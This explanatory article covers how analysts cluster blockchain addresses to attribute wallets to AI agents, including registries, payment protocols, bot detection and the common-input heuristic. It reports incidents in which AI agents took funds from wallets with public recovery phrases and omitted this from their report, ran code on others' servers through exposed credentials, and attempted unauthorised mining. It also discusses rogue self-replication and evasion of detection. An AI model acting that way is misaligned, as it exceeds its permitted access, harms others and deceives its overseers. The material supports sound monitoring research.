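# Address clustering heuristics for attributing cryptocurrency wallets to AI agents

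## Addresses, wallets and agents: what is being grouped, and why

Address clustering means inferring from public blockchain records that several addresses have one controller. A blockchain is a ledger of payments that many computers keep in identical copies, and anyone can read every entry on the large public ones. The entries carry no names. Each shows an amount sent at a certain time from one address, a string of characters, to another. Companies and police forces group addresses for market research, compliance work and criminal investigation. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* (2016), a study of Bitcoin's first seven years, defines the goal as dividing all the addresses seen so far into the largest sets that one entity probably controls, called clusters.

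Some of those entities are now AI agents, programs built around a language model that can take actions, including making payments, as well as produce text. Analysts developed their methods on people, exchanges and criminal markets. Applying these methods to agents is difficult from the start because "the same agent" has at least four meanings, while "the same person" is fairly clear.

### Keys, addresses and wallets

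Every ordinary address has a private key, a secret number too large to guess. Software computes a public key from the private key and the address from the public key (on Solana, the public key is the address), and nobody can feasibly reverse the computation. To spend, the holder signs a transaction with the private key, and the network's computers check the signature before accepting it. A wallet is the software and keys that one party uses to control one or more addresses, while the coins themselves stay on the ledger.

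A program can create a new address in a fraction of a second, at almost no cost and without registering anywhere, by picking a random number. It doesn't need to store each number separately. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, a Bitcoin standard named BIP-32, in which one master secret generates an unlimited tree of keys and whoever has the secret can rebuild any branch. The secret is commonly encoded as a list of ordinary words called a recovery phrase. Grouping addresses requires inference because outsiders cannot see the tree, and two addresses from the same secret look as unrelated to them as the addresses of two strangers.

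One party can easily end up with thousands of addresses. Bitcoin's inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, advised using a new key pair for each transaction "to keep them from being linked to a common owner", and many wallets do this by default. Exchanges give each customer a separate deposit address, and an agent with a thousand customers could do the same.

Someone who holds a wallet's key can control the wallet without owning it. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, reports a case from June 2026. OpenAI had asked an internal research model to get a crypto trading app running on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum, but had given it no funded wallet. The model failed to obtain free test tokens, so it wrote a script that checked 362 addresses linked to publicly known recovery phrases, found one with enough tokens and spent them on fees. It left the spending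 out of its final report, and OpenAI found out three months later. The tokens had little real-world value, but the case is awkward for clustering because anyone who knew the phrase could sign, and the ledger entry would look the same whoever did.

It is also normal for an operator and an agent to share control of a wallet. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, distinguish Ethereum's original accounts, each controlled by a single private key, from smart accounts, which are programs on the blockchain with their own rules about who may spend what. For example, a smart account can accept the operator's key for everything and an agent's key only for small sums until a set date. Since Ethereum's Pectra upgrade, original accounts can also take on program code, so the two types are no longer as distinct. Avalanche's developer tutorial *Autonomous AI Agent* describes a simpler arrangement,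 in which the operator's main wallet sends a limited budget to a second wallet, the agent signs payments from it automatically, and the operator can withdraw what is left. A workable definition of an agent wallet is one from which an AI agent can start payments, whoever else also holds its keys. This definition leaves open whose money is in the wallet.

### One small payment on four ledgers

Suppose an agent buys a little server time. What the purchase leaves on record depends on the kind of ledger.

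Bitcoin's ledger records outputs, which are amounts of bitcoin each locked to an address, rather than balances. A payment must spend each output it uses in full. Suppose the agent's wallet has an output of 0.0003 bitcoin at one address and one of 0.0004 at another, and the price is 0.0005. Neither output is enough, so the wallet builds a transaction that spends both and creates two new outputs: 0.0005 for the seller, and 0.00019 for a fresh address of the agent's own, called the change address. The remaining 0.00001 is the fee. Three of the agent's addresses now appear in one public transaction, and the oldest clustering rules use this to group addresses.

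Ethereum works more like a bank's books. Each account has a balance, and a payment of 0.01 ether lowers the sender's balance by that amount plus a fee and raises the seller's by 0.01. The rest of the sender's balance stays in the account, so there is no change address. An ordinary transaction also has exactly one sending account. If the agent has its ether in two accounts and neither covers the price, it must first move ether from one to the other. That transfer is recorded separately, and it may or may not mean that the same party controls both accounts.

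Base is a network that the exchange Coinbase built on top of Ethereum. It uses the same account format, so one private key gives the same address on both. Payments on Base are often in USDC, a token meant to be worth one dollar. Each token has its own table of balances inside a program on the blockchain. A payment of five cents subtracts 0.05 from one row of the USDC table and adds it to another, while the fee comes out of an ether balance, which may belong to someone else. To find out what an address holds, you have to look it up in the table of every relevant token.

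Solana also keeps balances, but it holds each token balance in a separate account that belongs to a main address. The same five-cent payment runs from the agent's USDC account to the seller's. The ledger records the owner of each token account, so an analyst can link these accounts to the main address by reading a field, with no guesswork. An analyst who skips that step counts one holder several times. Several accounts can sign a Solana transaction, and the one that pays the fee may have nothing to do with the buyer.

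### Why anyone wants to know what agents hold

Language models cost money to run. Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *on the loose* argues that this cost is the only thing intrinsic to AI that keeps agents from copying themselves without limit. An agent outside human control would have to find the money or computing power. In 2024 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, described the danger of "rogue replication", in which agents that no human controls obtain resources and use them to run more copies. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) later built RepliBench, a test suite for the abilities this requires, and one of its four categories is acquiring money or compute.

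In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) define an agent as self-funding when its expected revenue over a period at least equals its costs, which are the sum of model calls, outside tools, server rental, transaction fees and waste from failed attempts. An agent that earns less than it spends can run only until its balance is gone. They cite a very low running cost of about $1 an hour, which one model's makers report under certain configurations. At that rate, an agent with $240 lasts ten days with no income, or twenty-four days if it earns $14 a day. A line of agents survives takedowns when new instances start faster than somebody shuts old ones down. Each new instance needs a paid server, so total holdings give some indication of how fast such a population could grow. Qu and colleagues argue that the money is likely to be in cryptocurrency because an agent has no legal identity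 to show a bank, and a wallet requires only a key.

This reasoning does not account for theft. Grigera Naón recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents used exposed login credentials and security flaws to run code on the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They needed no wallet to do this. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that an Alibaba-affiliated team caught an agent attempting unauthorised cryptocurrency mining during training, which would turn somebody else's computing power into coins. A low total on the blockchain would therefore be only mildly reassuring.

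Some AI agents already have wallets, and some pay for their own copies, but nearly all reports of them come from people with something to promote. Coinbase has a tool to "give any agent a wallet", a headline that White made fun of in *Coinbase must be concerned I'm at risk of running out of material*. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes Spore.fun, an experiment in which an agent can produce two child agents once the market valuation of its token passes a threshold. If a child's valuation falls too low, the child "dies" and its remaining assets go back to the parent. Human token holders vote on what the children will be like. In 2026 Alby, a company that makes Bitcoin payment software, advertised an agent that had started a "child" bot and paid for its own infrastructure over the Lightning network. Lightning settles most payments off the Bitcoin ledger, so a clustering study would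 miss most of that agent's spending.

Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control ar putea să nu fie*, an article in Romanian, summarises a report by Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, on "sovereign" agents that would acquire compute, copy themselves and resist shutdown. Hayum's example is Conway, a platform from February 2026 whose developers said they had created an AI able to fund itself, reproduce and evolve without human help. He adds that agents' abilities were limited then but have advanced considerably since.

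Agents seem to have earned little so far. On iLands, a platform where agents must pay for their own computing power, 173 had gone dormant for lack of money by September 2026, according to Dagens PS's *AI föder AI, medan agenter tigger pengar för ”överlevnad*. The company counted more than 89,000 agents in early October. One of them, Wren, offered a local newspaper 700 words for $75 and noted in its log that it had resources for five more days. Balances like these may be kept in a company's private books, which blockchain analysis cannot reach. OhmyNews' *'사용자 사망' 알리자, AI가 가장 먼저 한 행동... 섬뜩했다* reports a claim by a developer who goes by Vechen that, after he told a model its owner had died, it opened a crypto wallet, started about forty sub-agents and won roughly $5 in online contests in thirty hours. Nobody seems to have checked this independently. Even if the claim is true, $5 would not cover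 thirty hours at a dollar an hour, and the activity stopped when Vechen cut the connections.

### Four things "one agent" can mean

Vechen's experiment had one wallet, one set-up, one developer and some forty running processes. Any of these is a reasonable basis for counting agents, so the experiment could be said to have had one agent or about forty.

The smallest unit is the running instance, a single process with its own working memory. The second is the deployment, one installation of an agent with its instructions and keys, which may run as several instances at once. The third is all the agents of one operator, the person or organisation that deploys them. The fourth is a population of copies, all descended from a common ancestor, whoever runs them now. Qu and colleagues call this last unit a lineage, since shutting down one member leaves the rest running.

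Formal models do not settle what counts as one agent. Xia and colleagues define an agent as a bundle of an identifier, a set of keys, declared capabilities, an underlying model and a level of autonomy. Two processes running side by side that share all five would count as one agent, while a copy that generates new keys would count as a separate agent.

An address also does not reveal what software is using it. An operator can swap one model for another under the same key, and the ledger will not show the change. Suzuki has built an exception on Solana's test network, an agent whose neural-network weights are derived from its private key and checked at every step. The method does not carry over to a trained language model, because the agent's 416 weights are in effect random numbers generated from the key. It also could not distinguish two copies of the agent that share a key, since their weights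 would be identical.

How copies handle money decides which of the four units a ledger could ever reveal. Qu and colleagues sketch three arrangements:

- With a shared wallet, all copies draw on one pool that the developer set up. Addresses cannot separate the copies, since there is nothing to separate.
- With independent wallets, each copy has its own keys and keeps its revenue, and the ledger may show no tie to the developer after the first transfer.
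- With dual wallets, each copy keeps a private wallet and sends part of any surplus to a second one that it shares with the developer. Those regular payments would link the copies to each other and to the developer.

They expect the shared and dual forms to appear first, because developers profit from them. If so, the early cases will be easier to trace, and a method that does well on those cases may do badly on copies with independent wallets.

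The right way to group addresses depends on the unit of interest, even when the facts about the addresses are undisputed. In an invented example, an operator runs a trading agent in two instances, the first using addresses *a* and *b* and the second using *c*. The same operator runs an unrelated research agent with address *d*. The trading agent has also paid for a copy of itself on a rented server, and only the copy has the key to address *e*. Grouping by instance gives {*a*, *b*}, {*c*}, {*d*}, {*e*}. Grouping by deployment gives {*a*, *b*, *c*}, {*d*}, {*e*}, and grouping by operator gives {*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*}, {*e*}. Someone studying the population of copies needs {*a*, *b*, *c*, *e*}, {*d*}.

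### False merges, false splits and how to count them

A clustering method can make two kinds of error. A false merge puts addresses of different controllers into one cluster. The classic case is Mt. Gox, an early Bitcoin exchange that for a time let customers import their private keys. The standard Bitcoin rule then put addresses from many customers' own wallets into the exchange's cluster. A false split leaves one controller's addresses in separate clusters. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* notes that, because of how Coinbase handles its bitcoin, the same rule never groups the company's addresses into one cluster.

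Analysts commonly measure both errors by counting pairs of addresses. Suppose owner A has addresses 1 to 4 and owner B has addresses 5 and 6. A's addresses form six pairs and B's form one, so there are seven true pairs. If a method returns the clusters {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}, it also groups seven pairs, one in the first cluster and six in the second. Three of these (1–2, 3–4 and 5–6) are correct. The other four, which link 3 and 4 to 5 and 6, come from the false merge. The method also misses the four true pairs between {1, 2} and {3, 4} because of the false split.

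Pairwise precision is the share of linked pairs that are true, here 3/7, or about 43%. Pairwise recall is the share of true pairs that the method links, also 3/7. The two are equal only because the method happened to link as many pairs as really exist.

Large clusters dominate the score because a cluster of *n* addresses contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If one mistaken link joins two correct clusters of a thousand addresses each, it creates a million false pairs, and precision falls from 100% to just under 50%. Small test sets can have the opposite effect and make a poor method look good. In the example with owners A and B, a method that lumped all six addresses together would have a precision of 7/15 and a recall of 100%, beating the more careful method on both measures. This happens because there are few wrong pairs to make with only two owners, whereas among a million addresses with thousands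 of owners, nearly every possible pair has different owners.

The scores also depend on the unit. Suppose a method groups the five addresses of the trading and research agents into {*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*} and {*e*}, perhaps because the operator first funded those four from one account.

| Unit of attribution | Correct grouping | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running instance | {*a*, *b*} {*c*} {*d*} {*e*} | 1/6 | 1/1 |
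| Deployment | {*a*, *b*, *c*} {*d*} {*e*} | 3/6 | 3/3 |
| All agents of one operator | {*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*} {*e*} | 6/6 | 6/6 |
| Population of copies | {*a*, *b*, *c*, *e*} {*d*} | 3/6 | 3/6 |

The output is exactly what a tax inspector interested in the operator needs, but for someone worried about self-copying agents, it includes the harmless research agent and leaves out *e*, the one address no human controls.

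## Finding addresses known to be run by AI agents

In the example of the trading and research agents, the analyst already knew which addresses agents used. Clustering cannot establish this, because a link between two addresses does not show whether a person, a short script or a language model is using them. Analysts therefore start from seeds, addresses that outside evidence ties to an AI agent, and use clustering to find other addresses linked to them. If a seed is wrongly attributed to an agent, every address clustered with it will be too.

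Calling an address a seed means claiming that a certain party can sign with its key and that an AI decides what gets signed. A signature can prove only the first claim. Even when both are true, the agent may be less independent than some promoters suggest. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) argues that a wallet automates an agent's payments, so a human doesn't have to approve each one, but does not make the agent autonomous, since administrators can still shut down the server it runs on.

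### How an agent gets into a public registry

The most obvious place to look for seeds is ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard for public registries of AI agents that went live on 29 January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. On each participating network, a program called the Identity Registry issues a numbered token for every agent. The token has a link to a registration file, where the owner can state the agent's name, what it does and where on the internet other software can reach it. Anyone can register, the link can stay empty, and the owner can sell the token.

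A registry entry gives an analyst up to two addresses. The owner's address holds the token, and a payment-wallet field starts out as the same address. To change the field, the owner must supply a signature from the new wallet, so a changed field is good evidence that whoever held the new wallet's key agreed to the link. An unchanged field gives only the owner's address, which may be the operator's personal account, with savings that no agent can touch. The registry does not check in either case that an agent exists.

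A seed address from the registry also needs a date, because selling the token clears the payment-wallet field. Xia and colleagues describe a related standard, ERC-6551, which attaches an account to a token so that the token can hold assets, and whoever buys the token also gets control of the account. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, found that 1,816 of the first 10,000 registered agents changed hands within about two weeks, most of them in the first day and a half.

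### What the registries contain

Xiong and colleagues collected all 173,473 registrations made on Ethereum, Base and BNB Smart Chain up to 13 May 2026. Few of them seem to belong to working agents.

| Network | Registrations | No file linked | Valid file and a declared service | Share owned by the top 1% of wallets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 53% | 3% | 58.5% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 9% | 4% | 12.1% |
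| Base | 50,985 | 37% | 15% | 54.9% |

About 12,000 entries, or 7% of the total, have a valid file and declare a service. Even this may be an overcount, since declaring a service takes only a line in a file. Xiong and colleagues also looked for signs that owners had maintained their entries after registration, such as a changed file or a reply to a review. Only 0.9% of all registrations, about 1,600 agents, had both a fairly complete file and signs of maintenance.

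The descriptions in the files are not much help in telling agents apart. About 98,700 agents had a usable description, but they shared only 14,530 different texts. On BNB Smart Chain, two templates covered 85% of the agents with descriptions. On Ethereum, about a quarter of the descriptions were not about an agent.

Many of these entries were created in bulk. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 entries, nearly half of that network's total. The first 10,000 entries appeared in less than eight hours on launch day. Liu traced them to 394 owner wallets, ten of which held just over half of the agents. Only 72 of the 10,000 had a description file that software could read.

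Some of the largest owners are platforms that register agents for other people, so treating each owner wallet as one operator would wrongly suggest that a few hundred operators run everything. An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them, each to a different address. An analyst who took the first recipient as the controller would merge thousands of unrelated people into one cluster. Execution Market, a smaller platform, transferred 125 of its 194 identities to 40 addresses.

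Olas, a platform for autonomous software services, keeps 605 identities in one shared contract, and each corresponds to a numbered service in Olas's on-chain records. The contract's address is good evidence that the entries came through Olas, but it doesn't identify who runs a service or which wallet the service pays from. To find those, an analyst has to look up the service number in Olas's records. Xiong and colleagues point out that a platform can register or hold identities like these without operating every agent itself.

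Counts of registered agents differ between studies. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, found 386,665 identities on 26 networks on 3 August 2026, with 238,206 of them on BNB Smart Chain. Their counts for Base (40,591) and Ethereum (29,172) are lower than Xiong and colleagues' counts from May, although registrations should only accumulate. This is possibly because Jin and colleagues took their totals from a public registry interface, while Xiong and colleagues counted the registration events on the ledger. The Base count is a fifth lower than the earlier one, so the number of registered agents is uncertain even before considering which of them are real.

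### Several agents, one wallet

Jin and colleagues also tested how identities map to wallets. They drew a random sample of 746 identities on Base, BNB Smart Chain and Celo, another network that uses Ethereum's account format. All of them advertised a service through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for language models to call outside tools. They looked up each identity's payment wallet and used the owner's address where none was listed. The 746 identities had only 605 distinct wallets.

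The sample probably understates how common sharing is. Two identities that share a wallet can be detected only if both are in the sample, and this one included a small fraction of the publishers on each network. Some of the 605 wallets may also belong to ordinary web services that sell to agents, because a program that offers a tool through MCP doesn't have to contain a language model. The model is usually on the side that calls the tool.

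When agents share a wallet, it is impossible to tell from the ledger what each one earns. Suppose agents 17, 18 and 19 all list wallet *W*, and five cents arrive there. The ledger records the payer, the recipient and the amount, but not the agent's number, so the money could be for any of the three. Dividing it equally would be a guess, and counting it once for each agent would triple it. If all three agents have the same operator, the operator's total can still be calculated.

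For each payment, Xiong and colleagues worked out which agents had declared the receiving wallet at that time. They credited a payment to an agent only if no other agent had declared the same wallet, and discarded the rest. Each agent's total is therefore a minimum. Among agents on Base with at least one credited payment, the median total was $0.70 and the mean was $16.74.

Some agents are paid at addresses that the registry does not list. The Agent Commerce Protocol, a marketplace on Base, holds a buyer's money in a shared contract and releases it to the seller when the job is done. Xiong and colleagues checked 669 reviews that cited a payment as proof, and in 668 of them the money had gone to that contract. None of the addresses at which the contract later paid sellers matched a wallet that agents had declared in the registry, so an analyst who watched only declared wallets would miss all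 of this income.

### Addresses that pay through x402

Registries list agents that offer services. To find agents that buy things, an analyst can look at x402, a protocol that lets software pay for web resources in stablecoins (fixed-value tokens such as USDC). When a program requests a resource, the server replies with a price and the status code 402, "Payment Required". The program resends the request with a signed authorisation for that amount. A service called a facilitator then submits the payment to the blockchain and pays the transaction fee.

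The authorisation proves that someone with the payer's key approved this amount for this recipient, but not that the payer is an AI, because a developer's test script or a company's billing program can sign in the same way.

Identifying x402 payments takes some judgement, because the protocol leaves no mark of its own on the ledger. A payment in USDC appears as a transfer under a signed authorisation, a function that other applications also use. Xiong and colleagues counted every such transfer, which gives an upper limit on x402 payments in USDC. Jin and colleagues counted only those that came through 21 publicly listed facilitators, which leaves out payments made through unlisted ones. They found 11.6 million payments on Base over thirty days, worth about $639,000, or an average of 5.5 cents each, from 16,892 paying addresses to 84,314 recipients.

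Counting the transactions a wallet sends can understate its activity, because x402 payments go onto the ledger as the facilitator's transactions, and a wallet that only signs authorisations never sends any. Jin and colleagues called a wallet active if it had sent at least one successful transaction between January and August 2026, and 445 of their 605 wallets met that test. Some of the other 160 may have been buying things through x402 during that period.

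### Operators' statements and incident reports

An operator can publish an agent's address. If the operator also signs a message with the address's private key, the link between operator and address is as strong as the one in the registry's payment-wallet field. An honest operator can also list every address the agent uses, including those that no registry would show. Outsiders cannot check whether the agent runs the wallet by itself. Operators with a token or a product to sell have a reason to exaggerate the agent's autonomy, and payments leave the same record whether or not the operator approves each one by hand.

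Incident investigations can give much better evidence about who made a payment, because investigators may have the agent's own logs. In the Sepolia case that Grigera Naón reported, the model's script could be matched directly to the spending on the test network. This is close to ground truth, meaning reliable knowledge of who controlled an address that doesn't come from clustering. But it covers only what the model did during the incident. The recovery phrase was public, so other people may have used the address before and since, and a cluster built from it could include addresses of people unconnected to the model. When an agent has taken over someone else's wallet, the seed should be the agent's individual transactions and any addresses to which it moved the money.

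### Telling AI agents from scripts and people

All of these sources depend on somebody reporting the agent. Another approach is to examine the behaviour of every address and pick out those that look like agents. Older work of this kind separates automated accounts from people.

*Detecting Financial Bots on the Ethereum Blockchain* (Niedermayer, Saggese and Haslhofer, 2024) defines a bot as an ordinary account that has sent at least one transaction which software created and sent without human oversight. Its dataset contains all 270 accounts that sent a transaction in two blocks from September 2022. Two people labelled each account by hand and a third settled the 31 disagreements, which gave 137 bots and 133 humans.

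They then calculated 83 features for each account from about two weeks of records. The most informative included how evenly an account's transactions were spread over the hours of the day, how many it sent, and the highest fee rate it paid. Another was "sleepiness", the longest gap between transactions in each two-day window, averaged over all the windows. A low value suggests a bot, since people have to sleep. Other features measured whether an account favoured round amounts, as human traders tend to.

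The best model was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. It classified 83% of the accounts correctly, with a precision of 87% and a recall of 77%. Those figures imply that it misclassified about 12% of the humans as bots. Niedermayer and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and that very active accounts are over-represented because they are more likely to appear in any two blocks.

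This does not help much with AI agents. An agent that sends its own transactions is a bot by this definition, like a simple trading script or an exchange's payment system. An agent that only signs x402 authorisations would have no outgoing transactions, which most of the features measure. The data also predate ChatGPT, so the sample is unlikely to include any account run by a modern language model.

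Evidence from web browsing suggests that agents fit poorly into the categories of bot and human. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) tested detectors of automated browsing on agents driven by language models. Two neural-network detectors missed 39.1% and 34.5% of the agents. A simpler model caught all of them, but it relied on accidental signs such as the absence of scrolling, which a small change in the software could remove. The agents also had a distinctive rhythm, pausing while the language model worked out the next step. A blockchain doesn't record scrolling or mouse movements, only times, amounts, fees and the programs that an account calls.

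Korolev's *Population-Calibrated Graph Screening at 835-Million-Address Scale* (2026) describes a commercial system that scores each address by its position in the network of transactions. The system has a category called "ai_agent", but the name is misleading because the category's largest groups are routing programs for decentralised exchanges, bots that profit from the order of transactions within a block, and similar automation. A high score therefore means that an address resembles known automated finance, whether or not a language model is involved.

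The results also show how hard it is to search a whole blockchain. Ethereum has about 323 million addresses in Korolev's data, and the test set had 10,007 known members of the category. When the system flagged the top 0.1% of addresses, about 323,000, it found 78.5% of the known members, or about 7,900. Korolev says the share of false alarms cannot be determined, because nobody knows how many of the other flagged addresses belong to the category. When the system flagged only the top 0.01%, about 32,000 addresses, it found 28.8% of the known members. Even the 78.5% may overstate how well the system works, because a behavioural filter helped to define the category that the system then had to recognise from behaviour.

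No published detector seems to separate agents run by language models from other automated accounts on a public blockchain.

### A good detector with bad results

Suppose someone built a detector that catches 90% of AI agents and wrongly flags 1% of other automated accounts, which would be a large improvement on the 12% false-alarm rate above. If AI agents ran 10,000 of one million automated accounts, the detector would correctly flag 9,000 of them, but it would also flag 9,900 of the other 990,000 accounts. More than half of the 18,900 flagged accounts would not be run by AI agents.

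In general, if *p* is the share of accounts that AI agents run, *r* the share of agents that the detector catches and *f* the share of other accounts that it wrongly flags, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

With *p* = 0.01, *r* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.01, this gives a precision of 47.6%. If agents ran only 1,000 of the million accounts, the same detector would find 900 of them along with 9,990 other accounts, and precision would be about 8%. With 10,000 agents, 90% precision would require cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.1%. Catching more agents hardly helps, because a detector that found all 10,000 but still flagged 1% of the other accounts would have a precision of 50.3%.

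False positives cause larger errors once clustering begins. Niedermayer and colleagues count exchanges' payment wallets and customer deposit wallets as bots, and a detector for AI agents could easily mislabel these wallets as agents. If even one exchange wallet is among the seed addresses, clustering could add a very large number of customers' addresses to the "agent" total.

One remedy is to use the detector only where agents are common. If AI agents run 300 of 1,000 wallets from a registry, the same detector would find 270 of them and wrongly flag 7 of the other wallets, a precision of 97%. This assumes that the detector works equally well on registered wallets, which would need testing. Using a registry also limits the search to agents whose operators chose to list them.

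### Agents that avoid notice

An agent won't be registered if it or its operator wants to keep it hidden, so the known addresses are a biased sample, and collecting more in the same way won't correct the bias. Liu makes a similar point about the 72 early agents with readable files, whose operators chose to publish those files and whose projects are probably more active and commercial than average. Such agents have reasons to keep one stable address that customers can recognise. A method that links their addresses well may do badly on agents without customers.

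A test by Korolev shows how much the choice of starting addresses can matter. He trained eight kinds of simulated adversary and checked whether his system detected their activity. It seemed to detect all eight when the simulation started from the addresses it already scored highest, but none when the simulation started from random addresses. The high scores in the first run came from the neighbourhood where the adversaries had been placed, so they were little evidence of how the adversaries behaved.

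A standard way to estimate how many members of a population are missing from a list is to compare it with a second list. If a registry has 1,000 agents, a collection of operators' statements has 800, and 200 agents are on both, then the registry has a quarter of the agents in the collection. It probably has about a quarter of all agents too, which would make the total about 4,000. But this works only if the two lists are independent and every agent has some chance of being on them. Commercial agents are likely to be on both, which makes the estimate too low. Agents that avoid both lists don't affect the estimate, which would be 4,000 whether there were 500 of them or 50,000.

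## Linking Bitcoin addresses that are spent together

The oldest way to link Bitcoin addresses is the common-input heuristic, the rule that all addresses spent together in one transaction have the same owner. Many papers call it the multi-input heuristic. In the earlier example of an agent buying server time, the wallet had to spend outputs at two addresses to cover the price. An analyst who knew one address could use the rule to link the other to the same owner.

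The rule works because a Bitcoin transaction needs a signature from the private key behind every input, so if one person put the transaction together, that person had all the keys. Wallets routinely build transactions with several inputs. *Data mining for detecting Bitcoin Ponzi schemes* (2018) explains that someone whose money is spread over several addresses could send several small payments, but a single transaction with several inputs avoids paying several fees.

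In the 2008 paper that introduced Bitcoin, Satoshi Nakamoto pointed out that transactions spending from several addresses reveal that those addresses have a common owner. According to Bitcoin Magazine's *The Scroll*, a history of wallet clustering, Fergal Reid and Martin Harrigan published the first academic study to use this idea in 2011. They used it to group each user's coins and examined WikiLeaks' claim to accept anonymous donations in bitcoin.

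### Building clusters with union-find

The rule links addresses within one transaction, and links that share an address combine across transactions. If one transaction spends from addresses 1 and 2 and a later one spends from 2 and 3, all three belong in the same cluster. Analysts usually compute these clusters with the union-find algorithm.

The program keeps a list with one entry per address. Each entry holds the number of another address in the same cluster, or the address's own number if it is the cluster's representative. To find an address's cluster, the program follows these numbers until it reaches an address whose entry holds its own number. To merge two clusters, it changes the entry of the smaller cluster's representative to the number of the larger cluster's representative.

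This example uses seven addresses, numbered 1 to 7, and four transactions. T1 spends from addresses 1 and 2, T2 from 3, 4 and 5, T3 from 6 and 7, and T4 from 2, 5 and 7. Each address starts as its own representative.

| After | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | seven single addresses |
| T1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | {1, 2} and five single addresses |
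| T2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 | {1, 2} {3, 4, 5} {6} {7} |
| T3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | {1, 2} {3, 4, 5} {6, 7} |
| T4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7} |

For T4, the program looks up addresses 2 and 5 and finds representatives 1 and 3. The cluster represented by 3 is larger, so 1 now points to 3. The program then links 2 with 7. Address 2 now leads through 1 to representative 3, and address 7 has representative 6, so 6 now points to 3 as well. Address 1 ends up in a cluster with address 4, although the two never appeared in the same transaction.

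A clustering program needs only 99 links for a transaction with a hundred inputs, not one for each of the 4,950 pairs, because linking the first input to each of the others is enough. *Full Bitcoin Blockchain Data Made Easy* (2021) uses this shortcut and keeps only one list of addresses in memory. The order of the transactions doesn't affect the final clusters. In *Could Network Information Facilitate Address Clustering in Bitcoin?*, Neudecker and Hartenstein clustered all of Bitcoin's history up to November 2016, some 173 million transactions, in about half an hour on one large server.

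Suppose the analyst later learns that three strangers built T4 together. The correct clusters are then the three that existed before T4, which contain five true pairs. The merged cluster has 21 pairs, so its precision is 5/21, or 24%. Because the list does not record which transaction caused which link, the analyst cannot use it to split the merged cluster and has to start over without T4.

### Where the rule goes wrong

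T4 would be a CoinJoin, a transaction in which several users combine their payments for privacy. Each user signs only for their own inputs and shares no keys, so no single person could have signed the whole transaction. Gavenda, Svenda and colleagues describe several designs in *Analysis of input-output mappings in coinjoin transactions with arbitrary values* (2025). Transactions in one design, Whirlpool, typically have five or eight inputs and the same number of equal outputs, while the largest in another, Wasabi 2.x, have hundreds of inputs.

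*Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019) points out that the algorithm merges the clusters that the transaction's addresses already belonged to, as well as the addresses themselves. If five users with clusters of 200 addresses each take part in one CoinJoin, the result is a cluster of 1,000 addresses in which 80% of the pairs wrongly link different users.

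In a PayJoin purchase, the buyer and the seller both contribute inputs, so the rule puts them in one cluster. Bitcoin Magazine mentions a similar problem with the Lightning network, where two users lock up bitcoin in a shared "channel" and then pay each other off the ledger. If both fund the channel, the transaction that opens it has inputs from two owners.

Mt. Gox collected the coins from its customers' imported keys in large batches, each spending from many addresses. The exchange held all the keys, so it could sign for every address without anyone else. But the customers also still had their keys, and their wallets contained other addresses unrelated to the exchange, so linking the addresses in a batch produced false merges.

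Exchanges and other custodians, companies that hold coins on their customers' behalf, cause a different problem. *Stablecoin Integration and Stress Transmission Through Crypto-Asset Service Providers* (Saggese, Sigmund and colleagues, 2026) covers twelve such companies registered in Austria. Customers usually pay into a deposit address or directly into a main wallet, where the company pools the money. The company records what it owes each customer in its private books. When a custodian spends from many deposit addresses at once, the rule correctly concludes that one party controls them. But the cluster's balance does not measure that party's wealth, because most of the money may belong to customers.

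On the other hand, grouping a custodian's addresses keeps an analyst from counting its internal transfers as payments between separate parties. Internal transfers made up 41.1% of the $50.4 billion that moved through the Austrian companies' addresses in bitcoin, ether and two stablecoins.

The rule also can't link an address that is never spent together with another, which is its most common failure. Neudecker and Hartenstein's data had 197 million addresses, which the rule grouped into 88 million clusters. Of those clusters, 65 million were single addresses, so a third of all addresses remained unlinked. The largest cluster, which included Mt. Gox, had 12 million addresses. A wallet's addresses stay unlinked if it always has one output large enough for the payment. Companies can also set up their wallets to avoid joint spending, as in the earlier example of Coinbase. Möser and Narayanan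 (2021), in *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin*, note that rules for change addresses can recover many of the addresses that the common-input heuristic misses.

### Filtering out joint transactions

Before clustering, analysts try to identify CoinJoins by their structure and exclude them. *Adoption and Actual Privacy of Decentralized CoinJoin Implementations in Bitcoin* (2021) describes a rule for Whirlpool. The transaction must have five inputs and five equal outputs, each within 0.0011 bitcoin of a standard amount (0.01, 0.05 or 0.5). Few ordinary payments fit this rule, but it would miss the Whirlpool transactions with eight inputs. Any filter this specific needs updating whenever the software changes.

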